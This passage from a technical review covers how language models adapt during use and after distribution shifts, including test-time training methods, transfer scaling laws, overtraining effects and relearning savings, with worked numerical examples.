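### Larger steps after larger surprises

Saka also tested whether the program should take larger steps when the loss is unusually high. At a base learning rate of 0.001, scaling the steps this way reduced the gain on books from 0.171 to 0.144 nats. The scaling factor averaged about 0.5, and interpolating between Saka's results for constant rates suggests that a constant rate half as large would have gained about 0.14. The scaling therefore seems to have affected the gain only by making the steps smaller on average. The most surprising tokens in the court opinions were docket numbers, which don't help predict the rest of the text.

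This result counts against using surprise as a general guide to learning, but the experiment didn't test sudden change. Each run covered one document and started from fresh weights, so there was no switch partway through where larger steps could have helped. The scaling rule was also a fixed formula, whereas a network could in principle learn which surprises are worth storing.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a family of models with learned control of this kind. Part of the model is a small network that acts as a long-term memory, and its weights change at every token. The memory learns to produce each value from its key, and the researchers call the gradient of its error "surprise". The update is

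Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M stands for the memory's weights, θ is the learning rate, and η sets how long a past surprise continues to affect the updates. With η at 0.9, 35% of a surprise remains in the update ten tokens later. The researchers added this carry-over because the gradient may be large only at the start of an important passage, even though the rest is also worth storing. The model computes η and θ from the current token, so it can drop the old surprise when the topic changes. It might also learn to ignore docket numbers.

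Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans beat transformers with the same context window and could handle more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, confirmed that the memory recovers some of the information lost by splitting the input into chunks. But updating the memory while the rest of the model stayed frozen was not enough for meaningful learning during use. The other layers apparently have to learn how to use what the memory stores.

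### Training the starting weights

Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they are, which may not be the weights that improve most after a few updates. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, trained for the second goal directly. If ℓₜ(W) is the loss on token t with weights W, the two training objectives are

- ordinary training: (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(W₀)
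- their method, TTT-E2E: (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here W₀ is the starting point and Wₜ₋₁ is the result of updating it on the tokens before t. During training, the program runs dynamic evaluation on each document, adds up the losses, and adjusts W₀ to lower the total. This requires taking gradients through the updates.

One toy experiment used a small transformer with all its attention layers removed, so it could remember earlier tokens only through weight updates. Over sequences of 128 tokens, dynamic evaluation barely helped with ordinary starting weights, but with starting weights trained to be updated this way, it brought the loss almost to the level of a transformer with full attention. The update rule was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that earlier training can make adaptation much faster.

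The full-size version has 3 billion parameters and an attention window of 8,000 tokens. During use, it takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens and updates MLP layers in the last quarter of its blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed during use, to protect what the model learned in training. Its average loss stayed below that of full attention for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it processed the input 2.7 times faster.

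Some of that advantage isn't due to adaptation. The loss was already lower in the first 1,000 tokens, before the first gradient step, when the two models perform the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because an ordinary model's weights must suit all the later text, while their model's weights need to suit only the next 1,000 tokens. Most of the average advantage came from the earlier part of the context, and the two losses were close by the end.

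TTT-E2E also loses details. In a test of finding a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%. With 8,000 tokens, which fit in its window, TTT-E2E always succeeded. Training also takes 3.4 times as long as for full attention at a context length of 8,000 tokens.

### Updates without a prediction error

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, added updates to existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. Their method changes the last matrix, W, in some of the MLP layers. After each chunk, the program adds

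ηVᵀZ

to W, where Z holds the layer's activations and V holds targets computed from the tokens that came next. The formula contains no error term, so a given activation and target produce the same change whether or not the layer already gives the right output. The table compares this with the delta rule when the activation is 1, the target is 5 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Times seen | Output under the delta rule | Output when adding the target |
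|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 10.0 |

The delta rule approaches the target and stops, while the rule that leaves out the error overshoots. In practice the program resets W at the end of each document, and training can adapt the targets and the rest of the network to the rule. Leaving out the error makes the method fast, because the program can compute the changes for all chunks in parallel and then add them up. In a related design, *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the target is the model's own internal state at the next position.

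Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without the updates. The updates raised its RULER score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but lowered it slightly at 4,000. This model kept full attention. In models trained from scratch with only sliding-window attention, the updates raised the score at 8,000 tokens from 9.9% to 26.8%, which is still low. Weight updates can therefore help with retrieval if the model trains with them.

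A model's weights can change without a gradient step. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (Khan, Ramji and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network that takes a question as input and outputs a small set of weight changes for answering it. The second network is trained on prediction errors, but it doesn't use them to produce the changes for a new question. This process resembles recognizing a familiar kind of problem more than correcting a mistake.

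### Models that write their own training data

A model can rewrite raw text into something more useful before training on it. In SEAL, the method introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the model generates a "self-edit" containing its own training examples and settings such as the learning rate. A fixed program then trains the model using these. Reinforcement learning rewards self-edits if the updated model gets the right answer, so the model gradually learns what to train on. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but SEAL allows only a narrow range.

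The SEAL team tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on eight grid puzzles from ARC, each of which gives a few examples of a hidden transformation. They chose puzzles that the model could solve with the best possible training settings. Without updates to its weights, the model solved none. The team then tested updates based on the model's own proposals, with five proposals per puzzle. These succeeded 8 times out of 40 (20%) before reinforcement learning trained the model to propose better updates, and 29 times out of 40 (72.5%) afterwards.

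### Context and weights in agents

An agent that works repeatedly in one environment can store its experience in its context, its weights or both. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using Qwen3.5-9B. They arranged 109 tasks into four streams: 22 bug reports for the Python library xarray, 21 file-management tasks, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and 44 faulty SQL queries for one database. They ran each stream in five different orders.

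The agent made 16 attempts at each task, but only attempts made before it had any experience of that task counted towards its score, so a higher score means that earlier tasks helped with later ones. Of the 14 mechanisms tested, four kept past attempts in the context under different rules, two updated the weights, and eight did both.

One weight-update method, GRPO, raises the probability of attempts that scored above their group's average. The other, SDPO, trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that is given a successful attempt or, if there is none, the feedback. Both change only a small set of added weights, which persist from task to task. The table shows success rates in per cent. Its last two rows use the context rule with the highest average, which keeps one successful attempt per task until the space runs out.

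| Adaptation | xarray | Files | Laboratory | SQL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context gave by far the largest gain of any single method. Adding GRPO to the best context rule raised the average by another 2.2 points. The two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3, so this difference could be due to chance. But GRPO raised the average under all four context rules, by up to 6.3 points. On the SQL tasks, the longest stream, GRPO alone did about as well as context alone, so weight updates may need more tasks before they help as much.

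Agents with past attempts in context spent less time looking up code and documentation, but they sometimes skipped checks that the new task needed. On the last SQL task of one stream, the context-only agent submitted all 16 answers without running a query first, while the frozen and GRPO agents always ran one. All of them failed, because the grader required the rows in an order that the task hadn't specified. When Mirtaheri and colleagues combined GRPO with context, the agents went back to running queries more often as the SQL stream progressed.

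The weight updates had unusually good data, with 16 graded attempts per round, whereas a coding assistant normally gets one attempt and perhaps no grade. The ranking also may not hold on every task. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fallah and colleagues in which weight updates beat in-context learning on an adversarial instruction-following task.

### Adapting without the right answer

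Some methods update a model during use without being given the correct answers. One common approach adjusts the weights to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, and another treats the model's most confident answers as correct. Both can make a wrong model worse. Suppose a model gives an outdated answer a probability of 0.95 and the correct answer 0.05. Raising the first probability to 0.99 lowers the entropy from 0.20 to 0.06 nats but raises the loss on the correct answer from 3.0 to 4.6 nats.

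Training a model on its own answers can reinforce its errors, even when the wrong answer starts out only slightly more probable than the right one. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to a wrong answer and 0.40 to the right one. If a program repeatedly trains it on whichever answer is more probable, with a learning rate of 1 on the logits, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.60 to 0.77, 0.84 and then 0.88 in three steps. The loss on the right answer more than doubles, from 0.9 to 2.1 nats.

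Training a model on its own randomly sampled output avoids this consistent push but provides no new information. The model's probabilities already match those the tokens were sampled from, so the average gradient is zero. The gradients at individual steps are not zero, so the weights wander at random. To improve, the model needs outside information, such as the rewards in SEAL or the graders in the agent study.

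TTT-E2E also trains on its own output after every 1,000 tokens it generates. Tandon and colleagues gave it 8,000 tokens of a book and had it write 8,000 more. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, predicted this text better than text from the full-attention model, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers. These results are encouraging, but the test included only about eight updates on generated text, too few to rule out errors building up slowly.

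Correcting a model's activations instead of its weights avoids unstable gradient steps, but it also has limits. In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues tested this approach on three models that answer questions about photographs. They created a covariate shift by degrading the photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur and fog. Accuracy fell by 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

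The correction rescaled the activations for the damaged images so that their average and spread matched those for clean images. All the weights stayed frozen, so the experiment doesn't show whether weight updates would have worked. The better of two versions recovered only 9% to 15% of the lost accuracy. Even small networks trained on matched pairs of clean and damaged images, which no system in use would have, recovered at most a quarter of the loss.

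Piórczyński and colleagues found that the damage changed the activations in a different direction for nearly every image and for each part of an image, so a single correction could remove little of the change. Changes in contrast were the main exception, because they affect the whole picture in much the same way. On two of the three models, the correction recovered more than half the loss they caused. A book's vocabulary and style are also shared across thousands of tokens, which may be why a few gradient steps can help with the rest of the book.

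## Why scale and broad training can speed adaptation

One language model can be more capable than another because it has more parameters, trained on more text, or trained on a wider range of tasks. There is good evidence that these advantages often give a model a lower loss on new data, but much less evidence that they make the loss fall faster once the model starts learning from that data.

The difference shows up in the learning curve, which is often close to a power law. After n tokens of new data, the excess loss is roughly

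A × n^(−b)

A smaller A lowers the whole curve, while a larger b makes it steeper. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is 32 times at b = 0.2 and about 1,000 times at b = 0.1. Either change lets a model reach a given loss sooner, so recovery time alone isn't enough to tell which one changed.

### Pretraining as a substitute for data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much Python code a model can do without if it has already read ordinary text. At OpenAI, they trained some transformers on Python from scratch and fine-tuned others that had pretrained on 24 billion characters of text. They then estimated how much extra Python a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would have needed to match each fine-tuned model. This quantity, the effective data transferred, followed the formula

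D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. With 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 142 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. In the paper's measured curves the multiple is roughly 1,000, so the formula underestimates it by a factor of about two in this case.

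| Python for fine-tuning | D_T/D_F, 40 million parameters | D_T/D_F, 400 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 475 | 1,140 |
| 3 million characters | 72 | 172 |

Ten times as many parameters multiply D_T by 2.4 whatever the amount of Python, so a larger model has a bigger head start, but its relative lead doesn't grow with more data. Ten times as much Python multiplies D_T by only 1.5, whereas a model trained from scratch gets the full benefit of ten times the data. The pretrained model's loss is much lower here, but it also falls much more slowly as data is added. If the loss of the model trained from scratch falls as D^(−c), the pretrained model's falls as D^(−0.18c), as long as it is limited by data and not by size.

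Adding code in other programming languages to the pretraining text also raised k, to 210,000, and cut α, to 0.096.

With a small, fixed amount of Python, making a model larger soon stopped helping if it was trained from scratch, but pretrained models kept improving with size. Stray Python in the pretraining text can't explain most of the transfer. The text would have needed to contain about 0.3% Python to account for the results, in which case adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective data. When the team added that much, the effective data rose by a factor of 4.5.

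Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated the formula to a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. They estimated that 300 characters of examples would multiply its effective data by 2.8, which might help explain why a few examples in a prompt are so useful. They call the estimate speculative because it treats text in the prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning data and applies the formula to a model far larger than any they tested.

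The formula applies only when data is scarce. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification". They had done little tuning of the training settings and thought better settings might remove the effect.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried a wider range of data. The study took 15 saved copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from different points in its pretraining, fine-tuned them on small samples of five datasets and fitted the formula

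L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the unavoidable loss. G, the transfer gap, is what would remain of the bracket after unlimited pretraining. G ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for biographies set in a fictional universe. By the end of Pythia's pretraining, more pretraining on the same data could have reduced the bracket for the biographies by at most about 2%, so it would hardly have helped.

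The mathematics papers had the smallest transfer gap but also the flattest learning curve, so a small gap doesn't imply fast learning. At their fitted β of 0.059, halving the loss above E would take over 100,000 times as much data. For the house cat genome, with a β of 0.228, it would take about 21 times as much.

Barnett's formula assumes that pretraining cannot change β. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested whether it does. They pretrained models on web text for different lengths of time and then trained them on code or mathematics. The best fit was

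L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of pretraining tokens and D₂ is the number of new ones. Longer pretraining lowers the curve through the first factor but flattens it through the second. Leaving out the flattening term raised the prediction error by a third on code and by about 80% on mathematics. Barnett's form did slightly worse than the version without that term. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) fitted Liew and Kato's formula to small models and used it to predict the loss of models with 2.7 billion parameters. Their formula accounted for 91% of the variation, compared with 93% for the paper's own formula.

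The two factors containing D₁ combine into D₁^(−α₁ + α₃ ln D₂), so longer pretraining lowers the loss when ln D₂ is below α₁/α₃ and raises it when ln D₂ is above that value. Liew and Kato looked for this reversal in enlarged versions of small pretrained models, with up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but their results were too noisy to show whether it occurs, and the question is still open. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of 774 multilingual training runs, estimates how much computation it takes for training from scratch to become a better choice than adapting a pretrained model to a new language.

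Studies also differ on whether extra parameters or extra pretraining data help more. According to Barnett, *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) found that extra parameters helped more in experiments on bilingual language models. For images, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that extra pretraining data usually helped more.

### Fewer directions of change

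Fine-tuning often adjusts hundreds of millions of weights using a few thousand examples, which ought to be far too few to determine so many numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argued that this works because a pretrained model needs to change in only a few directions. To count them, they restricted the new weights θ to

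θ = θ₀ + P(v)

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, v is a list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers across all the weights. Training adjusts only v. The intrinsic dimension, d₉₀, is the smallest d that achieves 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, for example, the target is 76.5%.

They measured d₉₀ on two tests of whether a pair of sentences or questions means the same thing. The sentence test had about 3,700 training examples and the question test about 363,000. These are the results for their version of the method that also scales the change in each layer:

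| Model | Sentences | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

When the team pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch, its d₉₀ fell steadily during pretraining on all six tasks they tested. Across more than a dozen existing models, larger ones generally had a lower d₉₀. Those models also differed in how they were trained, and the team lacked the resources to pretrain a series that differed only in size.

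d₉₀ counts the numbers to adjust, so it isn't a direct measure of speed. Fewer unknowns usually take fewer examples to estimate, and Aghajanyan and colleagues found that checkpoints with a lower d₉₀ did better on test data. But a low d₉₀ could also mean that the pretrained model already separated the two classes fairly well, another case of a good start. The 90% target is also lenient on two-way tests, where guessing gets about half the answers right.

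Limiting the directions in which a model's weights can change doesn't necessarily improve fine-tuning. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text. The model learned less and forgot more with LoRA, a popular method that trains only small added matrices, than with full fine-tuning.

### Practice on varied tasks

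Broad training might also teach a model a general procedure for learning. Allan Raventós and colleagues tested this in 2023 by varying the number of linear rules in a small transformer's training data. With few rules, the model behaved as if no others existed. Above a certain number of rules, it could learn new ones from examples about as well as ridge regression.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how different the training rules were. Each rule was a direction in ten-dimensional space, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere. The training rules came from a cap around one pole, which they widened in steps of 15 degrees until it covered the whole sphere. At test time, each network saw 50 examples of a rule, with its weights fixed.

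Networks trained on caps reaching less than about 120 degrees from the pole did well only on rules inside the cap, while those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. With noisy examples, the transition came at about 135 degrees. In ten dimensions, though, a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so training at that width left out only a small part of it. Perhaps more impressively, some generalisation appeared from 45 degrees upwards, where the cap covers less than 1%. An ideal Bayesian predictor would have given zero probability to rules outside the cap, so the networks that generalised beyond it did so because they had not learned the ideal solution for their training data.

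Broadly trained networks recovered from a wider range of shifts than narrowly trained ones, but they learned familiar rules somewhat more slowly. For rules inside their own cap, the narrowly trained networks beat ordinary least squares when they had few examples, because training had already narrowed the range of likely rules. The broadly trained networks did about as well as least squares, which needs ten examples to determine ten coefficients.

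A result by Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, shows where scale could help. They consider a transformer pretrained on regression tasks of varying difficulty and then tested on a different mix. They prove that its expected squared error, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, is at most

4R√((χ² + 1)ε) + 2B

R is a limit on the size of the true answers, and χ² measures how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks. ε measures how much worse the network does than an ideal Bayesian predictor on the training tasks, and B is that ideal predictor's error on the test tasks.

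A larger network and more pretraining can make ε, and therefore the whole first term, as small as desired. If χ² rises from 0 to 3, for example, the term doubles, but cutting ε to a quarter brings it back down. Scale therefore reduces the effect of the shift. How fast the network learns then depends on the remaining term, B, which shrinks as the context supplies more examples, and shrinks faster for easier tasks. The guarantee is vacuous if the test tasks could never have appeared in training, because χ² is then infinite.

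The number of training tasks also matters. In theoretical work, Azizian and Hasan derive an upper limit on how much worse a model does on new tasks than on its training tasks. This limit halves when the number of training tasks quadruples, provided extreme tasks are rare enough.

In 2023, DeepMind applied the same idea on a much larger scale with its AdA agent. It trained the agent by reinforcement learning on a vast range of tasks with hidden rules in a simulated 3D world. The agent had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones, so training rewarded it for working out the rules quickly. With its weights fixed, it improved on new tasks over a handful of attempts, about as fast as human players did. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied training tasks all improved the results. The human comparison is hard to interpret because the agent had far more practice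 in that world than the players did, but the players had a lifetime of experience outside it.

### Knowing what caused the shift

A model that separates causes from effects may have less to relearn after a distribution shift. Suppose a company has ten teams and ten logging formats, and the team that writes a file (A) influences its format (B). A model could store the probability of each team and the probability of each format given the team, P(A)P(B | A), or it could store the reverse, P(B)P(A | B). Both can fit the old data perfectly.

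If one team then grows, only P(A) changes. The causal version has nine free probabilities to update, since the ten team probabilities must add up to one. The reverse version may have to update 99, nine for the formats and 90 for the teams given each format. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed using this difference to discover causes. Their method trains both versions on the old data, gives them a few examples from after the change, and treats the one that adapts faster as the causal one.

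Rémi Le Priol and colleagues showed in 2020 that this test can give the wrong answer. The speed of gradient training depends on both the number of parameters and how far they have to move, and the reverse version can adapt faster when the change is to the effect.

For example, suppose a company has two teams. Team 1 writes 90% of the files and uses format 1 in 90% of them, while team 2 uses format 1 in 10% of its own. The company then orders both teams to use format 1 in 90% of their files. The causal version has to move one logit by 4.4. The reverse version has to move three, by 0.7, 2.2 and 2.2, but the total squared distance is about 10, compared with 19 for the causal version. The reverse version would probably adapt faster, even though it reverses cause and effect.

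In a related theorem from 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The shifts are interventions on variables in the environment, or mixtures of them. They assume that the agent's decision doesn't influence the other variables that determine its payoff, and that no single decision is best under every shift.

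The theorem also assumes that the agent's policy can depend on which shift has occurred. It therefore shows what an agent must know to cope with a shift, but not how many examples the agent would need to recognise one. It gives a reason to expect causal knowledge in a very robust agent, but no evidence that today's language models adapt quickly because they have it.

### When more training makes adaptation harder

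Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They used saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following and about 2% lower on several general tests. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

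The saved copies came from one training run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as amount of data. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues trained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

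Their theory of a simple linear network suggests why. Training picks up strong features first and weaker ones later. Each new feature improves the predictions but also adds to the error that noise causes. With d input dimensions and noise of variance γ², learning a feature weaker than 2dγ² makes the noisy network's predictions worse.

When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each small model, the longest-trained models forgot more of the general web text after learning mathematics or code, but they did no worse on the mathematics or code. They did worse on the new task in only two of the six cases, both classification tests. Much of this evidence therefore concerns what a model loses by adapting, and less of it shows that the model learns the new data poorly.

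Marek and colleagues found the same trade-off in very small models that learned Spanish after English. Language models can store only about two to four bits per parameter, so a small model trained for long enough has little room left. One model had 6 million parameters and had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter. When the researchers penalised it for changing its predictions on English, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter had room for both.

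With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot severely. With a strong penalty, the small or overtrained models did not reach the target within 100 passes over the data. Among models pretrained to the same loss, larger ones forgot less.

Spare capacity can also make adaptation faster. A high learning rate reaches a target loss in fewer steps but normally causes more forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained quickly while largely avoiding this forgetting by mixing in text that the model had generated before fine-tuning. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this text almost entirely prevented forgetting while the model learned Verilog, a hardware design language.

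A network that keeps training through many changes can also become worse at learning, a problem known as loss of plasticity. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported training a network to distinguish one pair of image classes after another. Its accuracy on each new pair fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a linear model would achieve. According to the review by Springer and colleagues, researchers have linked the problem to growing weights, units that stop responding and sharper curvature of the loss, but mostly in small networks or reinforcement learning. The problem may be much milder in large language models.

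Dohare and colleagues' network trained on many varied tasks, yet it got worse at learning new ones. Ordinary training rewarded it only for solving the current task, whereas AdA's training rewarded progress over repeated attempts. Dohare and colleagues kept their network able to learn by regularly replacing a small fraction of its least-used units with new random ones.

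## Faster relearning of things once learned

A distribution shift sometimes brings back data like what a model has seen before, as when a company drops a logging convention for a year and then returns to it. If the model's weights still hold part of the old convention, the model has less to learn and can recover quickly. That speed is weak evidence of how fast it would learn a convention it had never seen.

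### Savings and their controls

Savings are the share of training that a learner avoids the second time:

savings = 1 − (relearning time / first-learning time)

If a network takes 200 steps to reach a given accuracy on a task, forgets the task, and later takes 150 steps to reach the same accuracy, its savings are 25%.

The savings measure comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who published experiments on his own memory in 1885. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then timed how long it took to learn them again. After a day he saved about a third of the original time, and after a month about a fifth. Someone who can no longer recite any of a list may still relearn it faster than they first learned it, so savings can reveal memories that a recall test misses.

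The formula can also give credit for the wrong thing. Training on anything related might make a network learn the task faster, whether or not it had learned the task before. Suppose a control network has had all the same training except for the task itself, and then learns the task in 160 steps. Savings split into two parts:

savings = (first − control) / first + (control − relearning) / first

In this example, the first part is 40/200, or 20%, and the second is 10/200, or 5%. Only the second is evidence that the network retained something from the task.

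In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut showed how a neural network could recover old associations without relearning each one. Every connection in their network had two weights, one that changed slowly and stored long-term knowledge, and one that changed fast and decayed towards zero. After the network learned a set of associations, training on others degraded them. Rehearsing a few of the old associations improved all of them, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the changes from the later training. When associations are arbitrary, rehearsing one provides no information about the rest, so the network must still have stored them.

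### Returning to a lost language

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, measured savings in speech recognition models. They based the experiment on children adopted abroad, who lose their first language but may relearn its sounds unusually fast. Each model had 109 million parameters, and the team had about 1,000 hours of speech in each of English, French and German. In the main example, they trained a model on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French.

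The model seemed to lose its German during French training. To test this, the team connected its encoder, which processes the sound, to its original German decoder, which produces the text. Within 4,000 updates of French training, accuracy at predicting the next piece of text fell to 25.9%, almost the same as with scrambled audio (25.4%). But the German decoder could have failed simply because the encoder's output had changed format, so this result doesn't show that the information was gone.

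The model reached 80% accuracy in French after 3,000 updates, 30% fewer than a model learning French from scratch. It had no earlier training in French, so a comparison with learning from scratch would have shown 30% savings even though there was nothing to relearn. Part of this gain may come from the training schedule, since a new model starts with a very low learning rate.

The team then retrained the model on German and compared it with two controls that had never been trained on the language. The retrained model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than a model trained on English and then French. These figures imply that learning English first saved less than 2% of the steps, so most of the advantage came from the earlier training on German.

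Much of that advantage was in the four encoder layers closest to the audio input. When Plantinga and colleagues exchanged those layers between the relearning model and the French-only one, the gap in speed narrowed more than when they exchanged higher layers. According to the paper's abstract, the advantage disappeared, but according to its introduction, the exchange removed a significant fraction of it. More initial German training didn't always leave a stronger trace. In three of four language pairs, the trace in these layers peaked at around 5,000 to 6,700 updates of first-language training and was slightly weaker at 8,400.

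### Savings on a single fact

A language is a large body of knowledge, and many parts of it could contribute to faster relearning. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested individual facts instead. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 576 invented facts, such as that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. Each fact had three possible histories:

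- Learned: the model read that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
- Control: it read other information about Myrorak, and that zoridium is the element of something else.
- Wrong: it read that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Each fact had each of the three histories in a different run, so differences in difficulty between facts affected all three histories equally. The model then trained on about 3,000 new facts without reviewing the old ones. After 100 steps, facts in the learned group kept an advantage of only about 0.4 nats over the controls in the log-odds of the right answer against the other possible answers.

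Zhou then retrained the model on each fact separately. Averaged over five checks in the first 16 updates, the log-odds rose 0.177 nats more for learned facts than for controls, and the confidence interval excluded zero in all three runs. Facts with a wrong history gained no more than controls, so practice at answering a question about Myrorak's element showed no benefit by itself, though the wrong answer might have interfered with the right one and hidden a small benefit.

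Learning a completely new fact took about four updates, and relearning a previously learned one took about 0.7 fewer. That is a saving of about 18%, calculated like the second part of the savings formula. The estimate is fairly rough, because the new facts came from a separate set and the interval for one of the three runs included zero. The advantage was largest after about two updates and had almost disappeared by the sixteenth.

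The model had only partly forgotten the learned facts, so they also began with a head start. Zhou adjusted for this in two ways, and the model still relearned them faster. Between steps 50 and 250 of the training on new facts, savings stayed at about 0.18 to 0.21 nats, even though the learned facts' advantage in the model's answers shrank and then partly returned, much like the stability gap. How well the model answered at a given point was therefore a poor guide to how easily it would relearn.

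### Knowledge that stays in the weights

In 2025, Junhao Zheng and colleagues coined the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance caused by lost task alignment, in which the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Brief training on a few old examples can undo the drop.

Suhas Kotha and colleagues found in 2024 that a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data can also restore an ability that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Changing the prompt leaves the weights fixed, so the model must already have had the ability. They argue that fine-tuning makes the model too likely to infer that a prompt calls for the new task. This fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which training can change the prior on a task without removing the task. Knowledge that developers meant to remove can likewise sometimes return after further training.

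Old facts sometimes return without a new prompt or any old examples. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on biographies of 4,000 invented people. For each question, such as a person's home city, they split the possible answers into two halves. People in group A had answers from one half, and people in group B had answers from the other. They then fine-tuned the transformer on 500 new people, all with answers from group B's half.

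Recall of the facts about group A fell to 12%, then partly recovered, although no one from A reappeared in training. After that it declined slowly. In a second transformer, which also had MLP layers, recall fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%. When the new people had answers from both halves, recall declined slowly from the start.

At the low point of 12%, the first transformer still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts. Suppose, for example, that the right answer has a logit of 5, its best rival in the same half has 3, and its best rival in the other half has 2. If fine-tuning raises every logit in the other half by 4, the rival there wins by 6 to 5. The right answer still beats the rival in its own half, and reversing the shift would make it the top answer again.

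### Why the shift reverses

Palit and colleagues explained the recovery with a simpler network in which each fact has a key, the vector that retrieves its answer:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is the same for all facts, e is different for each one, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A gradient step on a new fact also moves the network's internal state for every old fact, in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is roughly α. Early in fine-tuning, gradient steps on the new facts all push towards the same half of the answers, so these pushes add up, while the parts that differ between facts mostly cancel out.

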